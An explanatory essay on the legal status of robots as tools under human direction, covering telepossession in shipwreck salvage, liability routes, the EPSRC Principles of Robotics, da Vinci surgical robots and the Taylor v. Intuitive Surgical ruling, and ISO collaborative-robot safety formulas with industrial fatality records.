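# Robots as tools under human direction: legal status, accountability and human oversight

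## What it means to treat a robot as a tool under human direction

In their *Introduction* to a book on robots in the legal system, Gless and Whalen-Bridge adopt a working definition of a robot as an automated machine that carries out specific tasks quickly and precisely with little or no human intervention. Robots weld car bodies, hold surgical instruments, carry parcels and drive taxis. Nearly all of them have the same legal status as a drill or a truck. They are things that people use, with no rights or duties of their own. This status is the instrumental legal role. It leaves open who was directing the robot and who answers for the result whenever it does something of legal consequence.

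An American shipwreck case illustrates this arrangement. The steamship Central America sank in a hurricane on September 12, 1857, killing about 425 people and taking down commercial gold then worth $1.2 million. The wreck lay 8,000 feet down, 160 miles off South Carolina, according to the Fourth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Atlantic Mutual Insurance Company* (1992). Nobody knew its exact position until the company Columbus-America Discovery Group found it in 1988.

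The company wanted a court to keep rival expeditions away. Under the maritime law of salvage, a party that rescues property at sea earns a reward, but it can shut out competitors only once it possesses the wreck. Possession normally meant sending divers, who would bring up the goods or help to lift the ship. Columbus-America could not or would not send people to that depth, so it sent a submersible robot, a machine able to pick up anything from a small gold coin to an anchor weighing thousands of pounds. In August 1989 a federal trial court in Virginia gave the company exclusive control of the site. The law professor Ryan Calo reconstructs the reasoning in *Robots in American Law* (2016), a study of half a century of cases. The court accepted that a company could possess a wreck through a robot, which it called "telepossession," and set four conditions, which Robohub's *American law needs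 a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) reproduces from Calo's account:

1. The company has located the wreck.
2. It has live images of the wreck.
3. It has placed a robot near the wreck that can handle objects there.
4. It intends to exercise control.

The robot's camera and arm did the work of a diver's eyes and hands, but the intent was the company's, so the robot itself possessed nothing. Atlas Obscura sums up the result by describing robots as extensions of their operators. Possession did not settle who owned the gold. On appeal, the Fourth Circuit held that there was not enough proof that the insurers who had paid out on the gold in the 1850s had abandoned it, and sent the case back.

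Courts have continued to use the telepossession test, including in the dispute over salvage rights to the Titanic, but its scope is uncertain. The 1989 court stressed that a human operator directly controlled the robot's movements, and Nextgov's *A Brief History of Robot Law* (2016) notes that a submersible following a search pattern it designed itself might not meet the test. The Strauss Center's *Robots in American Law* (2016) describes a talk in which Calo raised the same problem, using the example of submarines that explore the ocean floor without explicit directions.

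### Things and persons

Lawyers distinguish between persons and things. A legal person can hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A thing is something that persons can own, use and bring legal disputes about. Besides humans, legal persons include companies, certain Hindu deities in Indian law and, since 2017, the Whanganui River in New Zealand. Lawmakers and judges granted this status without anyone having to show that a company or a river can think. Humans act on behalf of each of these non-human persons as directors, trustees or guardians.

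A legislature could therefore make robots legal persons without first deciding whether they have minds. Barfield, Weng and Pagallo's *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction* states that current law does not allow robots this status. Sophia, a humanoid robot from the Hong Kong company Hanson Robotics, comes closest to an exception because Saudi Arabia granted it citizenship. The book leaves open what that citizenship means and how far it was a publicity exercise. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that lawmakers consider a status of "electronic person" for the most autonomous robots, but the European Union never adopted it. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, addressed the question in its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*. Legal Futures reported that the Commission doubted any present AI system was advanced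 enough to warrant legal personality, but expected the option to attract more attention if the technology progressed quickly.

A robot is legally a thing, so a person it injures cannot sue it. Even if they could, they would collect nothing, because the robot owns nothing. American courts have mostly taken this for granted, treating robots as mindless machines and holding humans responsible for what the robots do. One court ruled that the animatronic animals at Chuck E. Cheese restaurants were not performers for the purposes of an entertainment tax. Calo thinks judges have an outdated picture of a robot as a machine that does "the specific bidding of people."

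### Four routes from a robot's harm to a person who answers for it

Suppose a warehouse company runs a wheeled robot that carries crates. An employee watches it from a desk and can stop it with a button. A courier steps into an aisle, the robot fails to brake, and it breaks his ankle. He must claim compensation from a human or a company, and he has four legal routes, each of which depends on different facts.

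The most familiar basis for liability is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The employee is liable if she was reading her phone when she should have been watching, and the company is liable in its own right if it gave her thirty robots to watch at once. The courier has to prove that someone was careless and that the carelessness caused his injury.

A claim against the employee alone may be worth little, since few employees could pay for a serious injury. Employer's liability, which English lawyers call vicarious liability, allows the courier to claim from the company for the employee's carelessness in the course of her work, even if the company chose, trained and equipped her well. The courier must still show that the employee was at fault. The robot is not an employee, so its wrong turn does not by itself make the company liable as an employer.

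If the employee was alert but the robot's distance sensor misread the shiny warehouse floor, the courier can bring a product liability claim against the manufacturer. Under the British Consumer Protection Act 1987, he must show that the product was defective and that the defect injured him, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Sometimes the employee was attentive and the sensor worked to a proper standard, but the robot met a combination of circumstances that no one had planned for. The courier can then recover only if the operator, the company running the robot, is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay simply because it ran the machine and the machine did the harm. No-fault product liability is also strict, but it requires a defect. Legal systems have long applied strict liability to some dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or blasting with explosives. Whether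 it extends to a warehouse robot depends on the country, and where it does not, the courier may bear the loss himself.

English law comes close to that last outcome. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology. In its July 2026 statement on AI, it concluded that existing law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons, summarizing the earlier draft, explains that those who develop, deploy or operate an AI system are generally liable for its harms only if they were negligent, with the 1987 Act as an exception. The final statement left the draft's position largely unchanged, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). How the 1987 Act applies to software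 is unclear, and the Law Commission has been consulting on reform.

Courts are also reluctant to hold anyone liable for consequences that no one could have foreseen. Calo illustrates this with an old case, which Nextgov retells, in which a mill company used explosives to clear a roadway. A nearby mink farmer said the blasts so distressed his minks that they ate their young. The court refused damages because it held that this was not a foreseeable consequence of blasting. A robot that finds its own solutions to problems may produce more unforeseen consequences, and it is hard to predict which of them a court would call foreseeable.

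### Four ways of directing a robot

Much in the courier's case depends on what the employee at the desk could see and do. That varies with how people direct the robot, and most robots now in use fit one of four arrangements.

A surgeon who operates with a robot usually moves hand controls at a console, and the instruments inside the patient follow. The surgeon decides on each movement as it happens and can stop an instrument by holding its control still. The camera gives a close view of the operating site but shows little of the area around it. The patient is normally in the same room, so the surgical team can also step in by hand.

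A person working beside a robot may not be steering it at all. A factory worker who shares a bench with a robot arm can see the whole machine directly. He can step back or press an emergency stop, and he can push some arms aside, but he often cannot tell what the arm will do next. An engineer may have programmed its task months earlier, in which case much of the human direction took place before the worker arrived.

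Teleoperation is the control of a robot's movements by a human at a distance, whether across a room or across an ocean. The surgeon's console is technically a short-range example. At greater distances, the operator sees only what the cameras and sensors send back, slightly late, and cannot walk over for a better look. If the connection fails, the operator loses both sight and control, so the robot needs some safe behavior to fall back on. Columbus-America's crew worked this way from the surface, which is why live images and an arm that could handle objects mattered so much to the court.

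In the loosest arrangement, the robot chooses its own movements while a supervisor watches and can stop it, correct it or take over. Airline pilots have long supervised autopilots this way. A supervisor may have a full view of one robot or only a row of status lights for twenty. Even a full view seldom shows why the robot is doing what it does. The supervisor also needs enough time to intervene. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and react, a delivery robot moving at two meters per second will travel four meters in that time, and a car moving at thirty meters per second will travel sixty.

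Even with ample time, a supervisor may fail to act because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or action without checking it enough. Someone who has watched a robot perform well for weeks may see a warning sign and let it pass.

A single robot can switch between these arrangements within minutes. A delivery robot may drive itself along a sidewalk under supervision until it reaches a blocked crossing, where a remote operator takes the controls. The arrangement in force when an accident happens can therefore matter a great deal.

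### The tool model and an objection to it

The best-known statement of the view that robots are tools comes from Britain. In September 2010 two public funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, brought together a group from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The group drafted five rules, which appeared online in 2011 as the Principles of Robotics. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) formally published the text as *Principles of robotics*.

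The group began by rejecting the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, under which a robot must not harm humans, must obey them and must protect itself. It objected on practical grounds that no robot can know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. Its more basic objection was that Asimov addressed his laws to robots, when only the people who design, sell and use robots can obey a law. The group therefore wrote its rules for those people.

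The second rule is the core of the model: "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents." The group ruled out placing legal or moral responsibility on the robot, but accepted in its commentary that responsibility may fall on different people. Designers may have to think ahead because some robots learn and change their behavior, while users may put a robot to purposes its designers never imagined. An owner may have to supervise a user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. Designer and user can share the fault if the design and the user's modifications together caused a malfunction.

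Because a human must always answer for a robot, the fifth rule is that people should be able to find out who that human is. Britain registers the person responsible for each car but does not register the owners of dogs and cats. The group preferred the car model and suggested a license and register, or a searchable online record for every robot. The remaining rules are that robots should not be designed as weapons except for national security, that they should be safe and secure like other products, and that their makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.

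The rules are not law. Boden and colleagues describe them as a living document meant to inform debate, although a British Standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, incorporated them in 2016. The rules' claim that a robot is never legally responsible for anything is a fair description of the law. The further claim that "a human will be to blame" whenever a robot malfunctions and causes damage is much bolder, and the courier's unforeseeable accident may be a counterexample. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out an awkward implication of holding humans responsible and not robots, which is that every robot that takes over a person's job replaces a responsible agent with a machine that is not responsible.

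Some scholars who apply economics to accident law doubt that "tool" is the right word, because a robot takes over some of its user's decisions, while a hammer or a crane only extends the user's physical abilities. As a robot gets better at those decisions, its operator has less reason to second-guess it, and its conduct reflects the operator's choices less. The threat of a lawsuit can't make the robot more careful either, since it has no money or freedom to lose. These scholars expect robots to cause far fewer accidents than careless humans do, and they want liability rules that give manufacturers a reason to keep making robots safer.

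If the machine really made the decision, it may be hard to say who did wrong. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap", meaning a harm for which someone ought to be responsible but no one fairly can be. Whether robots create such gaps is disputed. The victim might still be compensated, since strict liability could oblige the warehouse company to pay for the courier's ankle even if nobody had done anything wrong.

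## Surgical robots moved by a surgeon's hands

The tool model fits surgery better than almost any other use of robots, because in most robotic operations a surgeon's hands guide every movement. The usual machine is the da Vinci system, made by the American company Intuitive Surgical. Surgeons first used it in 1997, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for certain operations in 2000. Justice Owens recounted this history in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.* (2017), a Washington State Supreme Court ruling about a patient injured in a da Vinci operation. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons carried out about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025.

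### How the da Vinci system works

The surgeon's console stands a few meters from the operating table, and its viewer shows a magnified, three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient. Robot arms beside the table hold the camera and the instruments, which enter the body through small incisions.

The computer that links the hand controls to the instruments adjusts the surgeon's movements before passing them on. Motion scaling shrinks them, so at a setting of three to one, moving the hand three centimeters moves the instrument's tip one centimeter. Tremor filtering removes the small, rapid shaking that every hand has. A clutch disconnects the controls so the surgeon can return both hands to a comfortable position without moving the instruments, much as one lifts a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) counts tremor reduction as a simple form of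 robot autonomy. If so, it is a very limited form, since the surgeon still decides where the instruments go.

Surgeons at the console have had to rely mainly on sight, but that is starting to change. Intuitive announced in September 2026 that its da Vinci 5 had received European clearance for force feedback, which lets surgeons feel some of the tissue's resistance in their hands (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

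A sensor in the viewer detects whether the surgeon's head is in place. If the surgeon looks up, the controls disconnect and the instruments stay where they are. The system also locks its arms when it detects a fault. Staff can clear some faults and carry on, while others require a restart. If a restart fails, the team withdraws the instruments and finishes the operation by hand.

Holding still is a sensible response to most faults, but a patient may be bleeding in the meantime. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) reports an experiment with a different console in which the robot stalled for 3.7 minutes while a veterinarian was removing a pig's gallbladder, and the software had to be restarted. *On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) cites a review of 14 years of FDA data on surgical robots that included more serious dangers than a stall, such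 as loss of power during an operation, instruments that moved when they should not have, electric sparks that burned tissue, and broken pieces that fell into the patient.

### Who answers when a patient is hurt

The surgeon is the obvious person to sue, usually for negligence. Since 2015 the FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to "surgical robots," to stress that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments. Under that definition, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure, as Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) note in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*.

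Courts can also hold the hospital and the robot's maker responsible. A hospital can be liable as an employer for its staff's carelessness. In Washington State, it also has its own duty to patients to ensure that its doctors are competent, which includes deciding who may use the robot (credentialing). The maker can face product liability if the robot was badly designed or built, or if it came without adequate warnings. When a robot has worked exactly as its designers intended, the adequacy of the warnings may be the only issue left to dispute.

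### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

On September 9, 2008, Dr. Scott Bildsten used a da Vinci robot belonging to Harrison Medical Center to remove the prostate of Fred Taylor, who had prostate cancer. Bildsten had performed 80 to 100 prostate removals by open surgery but only two with the robot, both with an experienced supervisor. Harrison credentialed him on the basis of those two, though other hospitals in the state required three or four. Experts testified at the trial that surgeons need 150 to 250 procedures to become confident with the machine.

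Taylor was the first patient Bildsten operated on with the robot without supervision. Intuitive advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to choose patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three such operations. Intuitive also warned that the patient must lie tilted steeply head-down. Bildsten did not attempt this because of Taylor's weight. During the operation, Taylor's rectal wall tore. Bildsten switched to open surgery and another surgeon repaired the tear, but Taylor suffered respiratory and kidney failure, became incontinent and could no longer walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

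Taylor sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice and the hospital, and later added Intuitive. Everyone except Intuitive settled before trial. By then Taylor's widow, Josette, was pursuing the case, and the only claim left for the jury was that Intuitive had failed to give adequate warnings. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten.

The question on appeal was whether Intuitive also had to warn the hospital. Intuitive relied on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a maker of drugs or medical devices need not warn patients directly if it has properly warned their doctor. Owens, writing for the majority in February 2017, answered that the doctor is an intermediary only between the maker and the patient. Washington's product liability statute requires adequate warnings "with the product," and the hospital was the buyer. The hospital also needed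 the warnings to decide how much practice to require before letting a surgeon operate alone. Owens compared it to an airline, which needs a copy of the aircraft manual as much as its pilots do.

The court also ruled against Intuitive on strict liability. American law exempts some "unavoidably unsafe" products, such as the early rabies vaccine, from strict liability because their benefits justify their dangers. The court held that a maker can use this exemption only if its warnings were adequate, and that strict liability is the standard for judging them. It threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial, in which Josette Taylor would no longer have to prove that Intuitive had been careless about its warnings. Intuitive could still argue to the jury that Bildsten's own negligence, in ignoring specific warnings, broke the causal chain between Intuitive's conduct and the injury.

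Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive owed Harrison a warning, but dissented because she thought only Harrison could sue over the failure to warn. Lawyers who advise companies also criticized the decision. Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, called it a significant and unwarranted expansion of the law, and the firm Morrison Foerster considered it an outlier that other states were unlikely to follow.

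The majority's argument is stronger on safety. A surgeon keen to start using a new robot can't be relied on to tell the hospital that he isn't ready, and the hospital can refuse him permission. It is less clear that a warning to the hospital would have saved Taylor. Bildsten had all the information and went ahead, and Harrison might not have been stricter. The case never depended on a malfunction. The robot followed Bildsten's hand movements, and the dispute was about who should have prevented him from using it.

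A more recent dispute concerns who may maintain the robots. In October 2026 Intuitive disclosed a $450 million settlement with hospitals that accused it of monopolizing the servicing of da Vinci systems, according to Law360's *Intuitive Surgical Strikes $450M Deal In Robot Antitrust Suit*. A federal judge in California still has to approve it. The case was not about injuries, but a hospital that cannot choose who services its robot has less control over the machine's condition than an owner normally has.

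### Levels of autonomy

Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) reported that surgeons use robots in almost a quarter of operations in the United States and control every movement the robots make. The claim about control is nearly right. Lee and colleagues searched FDA records, found 49 surgical robots cleared between 2015 and December 2023, and sorted them on a five-level scale called Levels of Autonomy in Surgical Robotics. The table shows how many robots they placed at each level. Its descriptions of Levels 4 and 5 come from *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

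| Level | What the robot does | Robots cleared | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | da Vinci |
| 2. Task autonomy | Carries out preprogrammed actions for a specific task | 4 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3. Conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone for joint implants |
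| 4. High autonomy | Performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 | None |
| 5. Full autonomy | Operates without any human involvement | 0 | None |

Of the other two robots at Level 3, one takes prostate biopsies and the other harvests hair follicles for transplants. At Levels 2 and 3, the surgeon must review the robot's proposed actions and decide which it should execute. Only 19 of the 49 robots came with data from clinical testing, though these included all three at Level 3.

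Other researchers number the levels differently. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* starts its scale at 0, for no autonomy, and *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. *Surgery 4.0* rates bone-milling robots at level 4, along with lasers that reshape the cornea and machines that deliver planned doses of radiation to the brain, but Lee and colleagues put bone milling at Level 3. A law that attached duties to "level 3" robots would therefore have to specify which scale it used.

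### Robots that perform surgical steps by themselves

Unlike bone, which keeps its shape while a robot cuts it, soft tissue stretches, slides and bleeds, so a robot has to keep adjusting to what its cameras show. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that controlled the arms of a da Vinci robot for part of a gallbladder removal, in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the body.

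The procedure consists of 17 consecutive tasks, so a robot that got each one right 99 percent of the time would complete all 17 in only about 84 percent of attempts. The team therefore trained the system to recover from mistakes as well as to avoid them. *ImitateCholec* describes the training data, which include more than 18,000 human demonstrations on 34 gallbladder specimens from pigs. In some demonstrations, the operator deliberately put the robot in a bad situation, such as a missed grasp, and then showed how to recover, according to the team's *SRT-H* project page (2025).

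Every three seconds, the system's planner examines recent camera images and issues the next task in plain English, or a correction such as "move the right gripper away from me." A second model turns that instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a newsletter article, reports that the planner chose the right next task 97 percent of the time but the right correction only 70 percent of the time.

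Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight pig gallbladders that were not used in its training. It completed the procedure on all eight without anyone correcting it, though it was about 41 percent slower than an expert surgeon. People still loaded new clips and changed the instruments while the robot paused. They could also have corrected it by speaking, because the movement model takes instructions in ordinary language.

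The 100 percent success rate is less conclusive than it sounds because it comes from only eight gallbladders. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding on eight in a row. The organs had also been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing.

Yee and colleagues moved on to live animals in 2026. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four live rabbits, and trained a system to remove the appendix using two general-purpose robot arms. The system then completed the operation in three of four other live rabbits. A surgeon told the robot when to move from one phase to the next: approaching the appendix, lifting it, approaching the place to cut, and cutting. The cutting current flowed only if five conditions were met, one of which depended on a safety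 lock that the operator controlled.

*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports that a senior surgeon at a console controlled humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026), a study on removing kidney tumors, states that autonomous surgery remains largely confined to academic research.

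That is true of soft tissue, but machines already operate on human patients by themselves where the target is rigid or holds still. Besides the bone-milling robots and eye lasers, Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch describe a dental robot from 2017 that places implants, apparently without a surgeon controlling it.

### Does more autonomy mean less oversight?

Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch argue that it need not. However capable the robot becomes, they write, people will still prepare the patient, keep them stable and position them correctly, configure the robot, and select its task and path. The gallbladder experiment slightly supports their argument, since a person had to reload the clips.

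Most of these jobs do not involve overseeing the robot, though. A nurse who positions the patient makes the operation possible but does not check what the robot does afterwards. Some of the remaining work may also pass to machines. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* tests a robot that assists a lead surgeon in place of a human, so far on artificial organs. How closely people control the robot therefore depends less on how many are in the room than on which decisions they still make and what they can stop.

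By that measure the surgeon in the rabbit experiment had real control, because the robot could not start cutting until the surgeon chose that phase. But the surgeon had this control partly by accident, because the software Yee and colleagues had built to recognize the phases failed with the camera used in the live operations. Better software would have taken that decision away from the surgeon, which is the loss of oversight that Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch say need not happen. Their claim holds only if designers deliberately keep such decisions for people.

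A surgeon who approves a plan and then watches can still be directing the robot if the plan determines what the robot will do. A bone-milling plan largely does. The surgeon checks the planned cut against the patient's anatomy, the robot removes only the planned bone, and the surgeon can stop it. A plan for gallbladder removal by a system like SRT-H would determine much less, because the surgeon would approve a goal and a sequence of tasks, and the robot would choose each movement from its camera images. This is closer to letting a trainee operate than to using an instrument, and the surgeon's control would depend on noticing an error in time to correct it.

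The law has so far treated both kinds of approval alike, because regulators have cleared only robots whose actions a surgeon can review beforehand. Lee and colleagues accept that putting the burden on the surgeon as the final decision-maker may be adequate for today's robots, but doubt that it will be for more autonomous ones. If a robot tore a duct faster than an attentive surgeon could react, the patient would have a weak negligence claim against the surgeon and would have to claim against the hospital or the maker instead. The reasoning in Taylor would then matter more, because a hospital cannot sensibly decide who should supervise such a robot unless the maker has told it where the robot is likely to fail.

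## Factory robots that share a workspace with people

Unlike a da Vinci robot, a factory arm usually follows a preset path, whether or not the worker beside it is paying attention. Engineers therefore try to protect workers without relying on them to pay attention. For decades they put a fence around the arm, and opening the gate stopped the arm.

A fence takes up floor space and rules out any job in which a person and a robot handle the same part. Since the late 2000s, manufacturers have sold robot arms, called cobots, that can work without one. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers can then either prevent dangerous contact or limit the harm when contact happens. Each approach can be expressed as a short formula.

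### What the standards cover

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that combine a robot with a gripper, sensors and other machinery into a working installation. In 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, for robots that share a space with people. It describes four techniques: the robot stands still while a person is in the shared space, the person guides the arm by hand, the robot keeps its distance from the person, or the robot touches the person too gently to cause harm.

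A new edition of ISO 10218 came out in 2025 and absorbed most of this material. The American National Standards Institute's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists safety requirements for robots meant for collaborative use among the additions to Part 1, and The Robot Report says these came from ISO/TS 15066. The rules for the finished installation, including the separation distance and the limits on contact, moved to Part 2. The new edition also sets cybersecurity requirements, since an intruder who can change a robot's safety settings can disable its protections. The United States adopted both parts as a national standard, R15.06-2025. According to Robotics and Automation News (2025), the American text renames the first technique from "safety-rated monitored stop" to "monitored standstill."

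The old specification is still on sale. ANSI's *Collaborative Industrial Robotic Package* bundles it with both 2025 parts of the robot standard, and the page for Part 2 from ISO (2025) describes it as a complement. That page is unreliable about the contents, though, because it also lists refined definitions of "anti-bribery functions" in the robot standard, a phrase that must come from some other standard. Where the old specification and the new standard overlap, an integrator should follow the new standard.

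The 2025 text uses "collaborative" to describe the job, not the robot. An arm that is harmless carrying a foam block is dangerous carrying a blade. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, a robot maker's account of the revision, says most of the major improvements are in Part 2, which now covers the application and the cell around it separately.

ISO standards are not laws, so a company may depart from them, but an American court can treat them as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Companies selling in Europe must also satisfy the EU Machinery Regulation. Part 2 applies only to workplaces that the public cannot enter.

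### Keeping a safe distance

Speed and separation monitoring is the technique that keeps robot and person apart. A scanner or camera measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must stop before that person can reach it. The minimum distance must cover all the movement between the moment the person comes too close and the moment the robot stops.

The person keeps walking the whole time. If v_h is the walking speed, T_r the time the system needs to react and T_s the time the robot needs to stop, the person covers v_h × (T_r + T_s). The robot, moving at speed v_r, covers v_r × T_r before its brakes act, and then a braking distance B. Two allowances complete the sum. The intrusion allowance C is there because a hand or foot can get some way past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. The other allowance, Z, covers errors in the measured positions of the person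 and the robot. The minimum distance S is therefore:

S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z

If the system does not measure the person's speed, the integrator assumes the person is walking straight toward the robot at 1.6 meters per second, a brisk pace. Suppose the arm moves at 1.0 meter per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 meters to stop.

| Movement or allowance | Calculation | Distance |
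|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| The robot moves at full speed before it reacts | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| The robot brakes | | 0.15 m |
| Intrusion and position errors | | 0.30 m |
| Minimum distance | | 1.19 m |

The robot must begin its stop when the person is about 1.2 meters away. The person walks more than half of that distance, so the result is sensitive to the assumed walking speed. If a worker ran at 3 meters per second, the robot would have to begin its stop at 1.75 meters. A robot that waited until 1.2 meters could still be moving its arm when the worker reached it.

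The robot's speed affects the minimum distance more than the table shows, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With the same brakes, an arm moving at 2 meters per second needs 0.6 seconds and 0.6 meters to stop. The minimum distance rises to 2.2 meters at that speed and falls to about 0.6 meters at 0.25 meters per second. Many installations therefore slow the arm in stages as someone approaches, so that it has to stop completely only when the person is very near. Stopping time also depends on the load and on how far the arm is extended, so integrators need the worst-case figures for their own installation.

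### Limiting the force of a contact

Keeping the robot at a distance does not work when a worker has to hand it a part. Power and force limiting instead allows contact, but makes the robot light, slow and blunt enough for a person to tolerate the contact. ISO/TS 15066 derives a speed limit from this by modelling the body part that the robot hits as a spring.

Pressing a spring of stiffness k with a force F stores an energy of F² / 2k. If F_max is the greatest force the body part may suffer, the most energy it may absorb is F_max² / 2k. The energy of the collision is ½μv², where v is the speed at which robot and body part approach each other. The symbol μ stands for their reduced mass, which takes into account that the person also gets pushed back:

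1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here m_H is the effective mass of the body part and m_R that of the robot. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permissible speed:

v_max = F_max / √(μk)

The specification allows a steady force of 140 newtons on the chest and 280 newtons for a brief blow. It lists the chest's stiffness as 25 newtons per millimeter and its effective mass as 40 kilograms. The energy limit for a brief blow is therefore 280² / (2 × 25,000), or about 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of an apple that has fallen one meter.

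Suppose the arm's moving parts weigh 20 kilograms and it carries a 5-kilogram load. Under the specification, m_R is half the moving mass plus the whole load, or 15 kilograms, which makes μ 10.9 kilograms. The speed limit is then 280 / √(10.9 × 25,000), or about 0.54 meters per second. The arm in the earlier example would have to slow to about half its speed.

A second limit applies to pressure, because a sharp corner hurts more than a flat pad at the same force. The limit for brief contact over the breastbone is 240 newtons per square centimeter. If the arm struck with an edge of only half a square centimeter, the permissible force would drop to 120 newtons and the permissible speed to 0.23 meters per second. Rounded edges and padding can therefore allow an arm to work faster.

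In the spring model, the person can move backward. A worker whose chest is trapped between the arm and a wall cannot do so, and the motors keep pushing after the first impact. The lower limit for steady force, 140 newtons, then applies, and the robot has to detect the resistance and stop or reverse.

The limits rest largely on experiments at the University of Mainz in Germany, where researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adult volunteers until the pressure began to hurt. The limits mark the start of pain rather than injury, so most workers have a margin of safety. No frail people or children took part, so the limits are less informative about them. The specification gives no doubled limit for a brief blow to the skull or face, so integrators try to keep the arm away from head height.

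These safety measures slow production. Coroiu and colleagues say the main practical challenge in the field is complying with the ISO standards without losing performance. A common compromise is to combine the techniques, so the arm runs fast when the area is empty and slows to a speed at which contact is safe when someone comes close.

Both formulas also assume that the robot is in normal production and the worker is in an expected place, but most recorded deaths happened under other conditions.

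### Who gets hurt, and when

On January 25, 1979, Robert Williams was working at a Ford plant in Michigan. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that robots from Litton Industries picked parts from shelves there and that the automated inventory system had developed a problem. Williams went into the storage racks to fetch parts himself, and a robot arm struck and killed him. The robot kept working, and nobody found him for another 30 minutes, according to *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023).

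Kenji Urada died in Japan in 1981 while repairing a hydraulic arm that he had not switched off. By most accounts he had climbed over a safety fence to reach it. The arm pushed him into a neighboring machine. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) write in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* that the system mistook his actions for an attempt to damage the arm. That is hard to believe, because a factory robot from 1981 repeated programmed movements and could not interpret what a person was doing. They also call Urada the first person widely recognized to have been killed by a robot, although Williams died two years earlier.

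American officials made a similar mistake when CDC's *Occupational Fatality* (1985), a bulletin from the federal public health agency, presented a July 1984 accident as the first documented robot-related death in the United States. Williams had died five years earlier. In the 1984 accident, a hydraulic robot at a die-casting company pinned a 34-year-old operator against a fixed pole after he entered its working area without cutting the power. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986), in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee*, report that he had 15 years' experience and that many people at the company considered him among the most adept with its two robots. The CDC concluded that the safeguard was probably better at stopping people from wandering in than from entering on purpose, and that none of the workers seemed to have recognized the danger of the pole.

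Layne, a researcher at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), searched a federal census of workplace deaths for words such as "robot" and "driverless." He found 41 robot-related deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, the robot hit the victim while moving under its own power, and 34 of the robots were fixed in place. The true number is uncertain because the census has no category for robots. Layne thinks he probably missed some cases, and EHS Today reports an earlier NIOSH count of at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015.

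At least 24 of the 41 victims, or 59 percent, died during maintenance of the robot. The share rose from 42 percent in the first half of the period to 73 percent in the second, but maintenance did not necessarily become more dangerous, since later records contain more detail. Layne did not count how many victims had entered a guarded area. Ten descriptions mention a robot cell, cage or safety curtain, but the victim may not have gone past it, and a short description may leave out a fence that was there.

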